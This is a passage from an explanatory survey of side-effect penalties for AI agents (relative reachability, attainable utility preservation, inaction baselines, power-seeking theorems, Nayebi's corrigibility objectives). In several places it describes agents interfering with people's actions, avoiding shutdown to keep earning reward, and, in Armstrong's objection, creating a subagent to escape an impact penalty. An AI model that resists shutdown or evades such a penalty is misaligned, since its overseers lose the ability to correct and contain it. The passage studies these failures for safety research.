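where n is the number of steps to goal i from the current state. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which is the chance of its ending at that step.

By itself, this reward makes the agent interfere, because a future task might involve the sushi. The researchers give an example of a world with two states that changes irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless the designer makes the second state at least a hundred times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

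They fix this with an imaginary second agent that starts the future task from the baseline state. The real agent earns the reward for a goal only when both agents have reached it. If the goal is n steps from the actual state and m steps from the baseline, it contributes γ^max(n, m) instead of γⁿ. With γ = 0.9 and m = 5, a goal three steps away contributes 0.59, the same as one five steps away, so the agent gains nothing from being closer to the goal than the baseline is. A goal seven steps away contributes 0.48.

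For deterministic worlds, this leads to a short proof that the agent has no incentive to interfere. An agent that does nothing is always in the baseline state, so n = m and each goal contributes γᵐ. Under any other policy, a goal contributes γ to the power max(n, m), which is at most γᵐ. This holds at every step and for every goal, so if there is no task reward, no policy can do better than doing nothing.

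The same formula shows that the method is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic worlds. The relative reachability penalty for each goal is max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0), which equals γᵐ minus the future-task contribution. In the example with m = 5 and n = 7, the penalty is 0.59 − 0.48 = 0.11. The agent cannot affect γᵐ, so lowering the penalty is equivalent to raising the reward. The proof therefore also applies to relative reachability with the inaction baseline, but not with the stepwise baseline.

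The comparison is harder when events are random. Suppose a human walks into the room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. If the human was going to knock it over anyway, the agent should let that happen. Otherwise, the agent should not break the vase itself. The agent can't tell which case it is in from an average over both outcomes. The comparison would have to use the same random outcomes in the actual world and the baseline world, which a simulator can arrange by reusing its random seed. The researchers don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

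In the experiments, the exact version with the baseline caused no side effects and did not interfere in any of the four gridworlds where it could run. Without the baseline, the agent removed the sushi in every episode. A reward for reversibility failed wherever the task required something irreversible. The researchers chose the largest λ that still let the agent complete its task, so, unlike in 2019, they did not need a hidden score to set it.

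The exact version ran out of memory in the largest world, where three boxes stood between the agent and three coins. A version that approximated the reward with a small neural network could run there, and its agent averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. In Sushi, the agent using the approximation interfered in about 5 per cent of episodes. None of the worlds contained the open door or a vase to rescue from a belt, so the experiments did not test either kind of offsetting.

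### Which effects should the agent undo?

Returning to the inaction baseline makes the agent close the door, but it also brings back the incentive to break the rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of the task. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase intact because saving it was the purpose of the task.

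They would leave this distinction to the task reward. If the agent received a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase was whole, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no point of completion and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

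Another solution, suggested by Vika, is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. The rescued vase would then become part of the baseline as soon as the agent received its reward of 50, but the open door would not, because the agent receives no reward until it reaches the store. This handles both examples in principle, but it requires rewards that are rare and come only for real success. Small rewards for progress, which designers often add to speed up learning, would reset the baseline too early.

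Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still an unsolved problem, because existing baselines either prevented all of it or allowed the harmful kind along with the useful kind. They proposed using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find the consequences of reaching the goal and protect only those from being undone. This would work for tasks with a clear goal state, but they left other tasks open. Naiff and Goel point out that timing also matters. Closing a door a moment after opening it is harmless, but reversing a change made long ago can do serious damage if people have since made plans that depend on it.

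### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines depend on doing nothing being a sensible point of comparison. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but for an agent driving on a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

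Inaction rollouts make things worse for any action that needs a follow-up. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps but does nothing afterwards in the rollout, so it cannot prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Following the road would be a better default for the car, but someone has to specify that, and the right default differs for every task. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent only what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause. If the designer had to specify what ought to happen, the penalty would lose much of its appeal as a general method.

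Recent work mostly leaves the choice to the designer. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which is either fixed in advance or supplied by a baseline policy, and subtracts a weighted rate of that harm from the outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses Kosoy's proposal for agents that can hand any decision to a human, where the reference is an agent that always does so. This reference would suit the car, since a human driver follows the road, but Kosoy uses it to judge how well an agent performs, not to measure side effects.

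### When every action changes everything

The real world is chaotic, so small disturbances grow. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and change who is born. Even an ordinary movement therefore makes the future differ in countless ways from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. According to Lindner and colleagues, an agent in such a world will do nothing unless λ is small, and the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. Describing the world more coarsely doesn't remove it, because the weather is already a coarse feature.

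Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single futures. The weather in a month is about equally uncertain whether or not the agent moves, so moving would hardly change the probabilities, even though it changes which weather occurs. They knew of no method that made this comparison in practice.

Krakovna answers that an agent may be able to preserve its options even where it cannot preserve exact states. If an auxiliary reward function gives reward for the presence of vases, breaking a vase makes that reward harder to obtain in every possible future, however much those futures differ in other ways. This answer works better for attainable utility preservation than for the basic form of relative reachability, which counts exact states. It also depends on choosing suitable auxiliary reward functions, because Krakovna expects that random ones over the real world would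 mostly concern things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules.

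## Do the penalties preserve options and limit power?

Attainable utility preservation counts gains in ability as well as losses, and its absolute difference splits into two parts:

|V(b) − V(s)| = max(V(b) − V(s), 0) + max(V(s) − V(b), 0)

The first part is what the agent has lost relative to the baseline b, and the second is what it has gained. Relative reachability normally counts only the first. Penalizing losses should preserve options for a goal that nobody has specified yet, and penalizing gains should stop the agent from acquiring power.

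### Losses and option value

Economic research on irreversible choices gives a reason to give up some expected benefit to keep options open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a natural area, when better information may arrive later. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often. Arrow and Fisher concluded that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should subtract the value of the lost options from the expected benefit.

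Suppose an owner can fell a forest for timber worth 6. Left standing, the forest is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Its average value is 5, so an owner who goes by averages fells it. But if a survey next year will reveal the true value, she can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 10 and fell it if not. Ignoring the cost of the delay, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is 2 more than felling now. That difference is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open while she does not yet know which choice is best.

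The penalties share the basic idea. They penalise an irreversible act before anyone knows which options will matter, and a large enough task reward can still justify the act. But they lack the information that determines how large the penalty should be. If the chance that the forest is valuable falls to 10 per cent, waiting is worth 6.4 and the option value drops to 0.4. If there will be no survey, the option value is zero. Relative reachability assigns the same penalty to felling the forest in all these cases, because the same states become unreachable.

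Krakovna argues similarly from future tasks. She told AXRP in 2021 that a broken vase can't hold flowers for a later dinner party. She accepts that breaking the vase wouldn't matter in an environment with no future tasks, but the standard penalty would still apply there.

A designer could supply the missing probabilities and stakes as weights on the states or goals. Krakovna suspects, though she isn't sure, that a good description of the world might make these weights unnecessary. The description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. It would distinguish a red vase from a green one if someone had a preference, but ignore the positions of molecules.

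Even with the right weights, a penalty on losses alone would differ from option value, in which gains can offset losses. In the 2022 model by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, the agent learns its true goal only after a delay, which is closer to the economists' problem.

Krakovna warns that if the baseline doesn't remove the incentive for interference, an agent trying to preserve options may try to control its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating those options.

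### Gains and power

The case for limiting power rests on results in Turner's thesis. He proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. An agent with a mistaken goal would then probably resist correction. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall far short of pursuing power, let alone enough power to disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also values other people's welfare. His objection weakens the argument that agents will try to take over, but it does little to address the concern about shutdown.

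*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues that became a chapter of the thesis, defines power as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over possible goals and R(s) is the reward for being in the current state. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does next, so the definition subtracts it. The factor in front converts the remaining discounted total into an average reward per step.

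The table applies this to the vase room, where A is the door, B is the far side of the room and C is the state with the broken vase. Each of the three equally likely goals gives a reward of 1 per step in one state, and γ = 0.9.

| State | V for "be in A" | V for "be in B" | V for "be in C" | Average V − R | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 0.97 |
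| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.33 |

Breaking the vase costs the agent two thirds of its power. The penalty relates to this quantity through the triangle inequality, by which the average of several absolute differences is at least as large as the absolute value of their average:

average of |Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(b)| ≥ |average of Vᵢ(s) − average of Vᵢ(b)|

Moving from A to C changes the three attainable utilities by −10, −9 and +1. The average absolute difference is 6.67, and average attainable utility falls by 6. Average attainable utility can never change by more than the average absolute difference over the same goals, so keeping that difference small also keeps the change in the average small. Power also depends on the current reward R(s), but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, differences in current reward can add at most (1 − γ)/γ to the change in power, or 0.11 here.

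The converse is false, because the penalty can be large even when average attainable utility does not change. Suppose an agent can achieve 10 on one goal and 0 on another, and an action swaps the two values. Its average attainable utility is 5 before and after, but the average absolute difference is 10. The penalty is therefore stricter than a limit on average power, as it must be to protect particular options.

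Krakovna and colleagues made this point against empowerment with their example of sushi replaced by a vase. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, or roughly how much its choices could reveal about what happens next. An agent that maximized it would avoid irreversible damage but also interfere with other people's actions. Turner considers his definition of power better than empowerment. But his definition is also an average, so a penalty on changes in power alone would also miss the swap.

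The inequality's guarantee is also limited because the stepwise inaction baseline compares acting now with waiting one step, and an agent that waits can often take the same opportunity on the next step. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 per step in a control room 100 steps away, and γ = 0.99. The attainable utility is 36.6 at the start and 100 on arrival. The first step towards the room raises it to 37.0, compared with 36.6 for waiting, and every later step also raises it by about 1 per cent. A scaled penalty is therefore about 0.01λ per step, which a modest task reward could outweigh. The inaction baseline would compare 100 with 36.6 on arrival and for as long as the agent stayed. Inaction rollouts don't fix this weakness of the stepwise baseline if the room stays open, because the agent could still walk there after any number of no-ops.

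### What the agent sets in motion

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong objected to the definition of the attainable utility penalty. Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve if it switched to an auxiliary goal. If the agent creates a subagent, a second machine that acts by itself, the penalty counts the subagent's actions only insofar as they change what the original agent could achieve. The measured change can be small even when the subagent has a large effect on the world.

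The obvious remedy is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but that requires defining a subagent. Armstrong compares a subagent with a boulder that the agent has set rolling. Asking what the boulder could achieve if it pursued another goal makes no sense, and he sees no clear formal difference between a boulder bound by its momentum and a machine bound by its program. Penalizing gains in anyone's abilities would avoid the need for a definition, but it would also cover people and give the agent a reason to stop them from gaining abilities.

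Armstrong's verdict depends on the baseline and on which half of the penalty is in use:

| Penalty on the agent's own abilities | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Undermined | Holds |
| Gains | Undermined | Mostly undermined |

The stepwise baseline does badly because a no-op never incurs a penalty, whatever the agent has done before. With the inaction baseline, the agent must still be able to do what it could have done had it never acted, even after it creates a subagent. Relative reachability with this baseline therefore still works when the agent can create a subagent, but attainable utility preservation loses most of its limit on power. Armstrong based these conclusions on worked gridworld examples and a general mathematical argument. He did not train agents to see whether they would find the loophole, but he expected a highly capable agent to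 find it.

Turner replied that the objection applied to his formula but not to the underlying idea, since an agent that really was penalized for gaining power couldn't avoid the penalty this way. He also proposed a new formula in which the only auxiliary goal is the agent's own task. An agent might become much better at its task without any change in its measured ability at an unrelated goal, but its measured ability at the task itself would rise. The agent's attainable task reward includes any task reward that a subagent's work brings in. Because a penalty only subtracts from reward, the agent's penalized reward can never exceed its attainable task reward.

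This version addresses the objection more directly but loses most of the protection for options. A robot whose task is to cross the room can do so equally well after breaking a vase, so the new penalty hardly discourages breaking it. The change in the robot's ability to cross a room may also be a poor measure of its power over people. The only test reported at the time used the off-switch gridworld, which contains no subagents.

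### Whose options, and are they worth keeping?

Both penalties measure changes in what the agent can do, so they can miss changes in what people can do. Suppose a household robot locks a cupboard and keeps the only key. The family can no longer get at its plates, but the penalty is close to zero because the robot can still open the cupboard and reach every state it could reach before. Turner responds to worries of this kind by arguing that an agent with a bad goal causes catastrophe by gaining power, so limiting the agent's own abilities protects people indirectly. That may be true of catastrophes, but it doesn't help with the cupboard, because locking it barely changes the robot's abilities.

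A penalty on the size of a change can favour the more harmful option, even when it measures the right abilities. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the controller of a chemical plant is rewarded for the rate of production and penalised for the mass of waste, relative to an idle plant. If one reaction releases a small amount of toxic waste and another releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen, the controller chooses the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still favours the toxic reaction.

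A penalty on waste mass is cruder than either relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a designer using attainable utilities could include goals that toxic waste would obstruct. But the designer then has to choose goals that cover everything people care about, which brings back the original problem of specifying a reward function.

Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She cites another example of Armstrong's, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people would mind only if the water were of some special kind. Rohin Shah wrote in March 2019, in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and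 still let the agent do useful work. He expected that achieving the first two would greatly limit the agent's useful work.

If the measure needs information about human values anyway, teaching the agent those values directly might work better. In the same discussion, Krakovna argues that the measure only has to be easier to specify than human values as a whole. A broad sample of things people care about might be enough, and one method infers such preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. She later added that a separate penalty could also make the reward function easier to interpret.

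Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, defines the limit by what happens to other people. In his small simulated world, people ask for water that may be clean or poisoned, and a fixed list specifies which outcomes for them count as harms. The agent learns to judge which actions would minimize harm, and a veto blocks the rest. In 486 test episodes, it caused no avoidable harm. Balogh also proves that if neither an agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the recipient, changing which outcomes count as harmful does not change what it learns. The controller of the chemical plant is in this position, since it would choose the same reaction if the toxic and harmless labels were swapped. Balogh gives up any claim to value independence, and his guarantees apply only to worlds whose relevant situations the designer has specified in advance.

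### Low impact as one objective among five

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives attainable utility preservation a smaller role. His aim is corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts shutdown and correction. The agent has five objectives, in descending order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
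4. Keep impact low, using a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs.
5. Earn task reward.

The off switch has its own objective, so its protection doesn't depend on a penalty for gains in ability. The agent maximizes a sum of the objectives weighted by α₁ to α₅, and the weights are far enough apart that lower-priority objectives can't outweigh higher-priority ones. For example, α₁ must exceed α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task reward.

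The fourth objective differs from Turner's penalty despite the name. In the single-step version it is

−(1/k) · Σᵢ |E[uᵢ before] − E[uᵢ after]|

Here uᵢ is one of k auxiliary utilities, such as whether the off switch works, and E averages over the states the agent thinks possible. The formula compares the auxiliary utility the agent expects before and after the action. It leaves out how much the agent could attain by pursuing that utility, so the link between Turner's penalty and power doesn't apply to it.

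Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act at once, wait for approval or shut itself down. With the required weights, an agent following any optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and puts minimizing the impact penalty ahead of its task. The second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning, and shows that the chance of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to those errors. Nayebi also shows that people benefit on average, assuming a human who switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests shutdown would be better than letting it act.

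The third theorem extends the results to many rounds and to agents that create subagents. It deals with Armstrong's problem by assuming that every subagent inherits the same five objectives. Its conditions are also very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all four safety weights. The margin for the impact objective is at most α₄, which is the smallest of the four weights, so the total is more than 4α₄. The theorem can therefore apply only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must give very little weight to anything beyond its next step.

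The theorem also covers loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if no safety failure occurs, it guarantees only that the chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96 per cent. The single-round result is therefore much stronger than the long-run one. Nayebi lists longer tasks and open-ended sets of actions as unfinished work.

### Later judgements

Turner wrote in 2020 that he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, partly because competing developers are tempted to drop safety measures that add costs. He still valued the research for what it revealed about agents' incentives. In his 2022 thesis, he wrote that it offered a way to reduce an agent's impact but no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

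In her 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna said she would be surprised if the best eventual measure didn't include a change in available options, but she was less confident in any particular formula. She thought a major contribution of the work was clarifying ideas such as interference, and that this would be useful even if nobody ever built a penalty into an advanced system. She also worried that a penalty that seemed to work could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out better safeguards.
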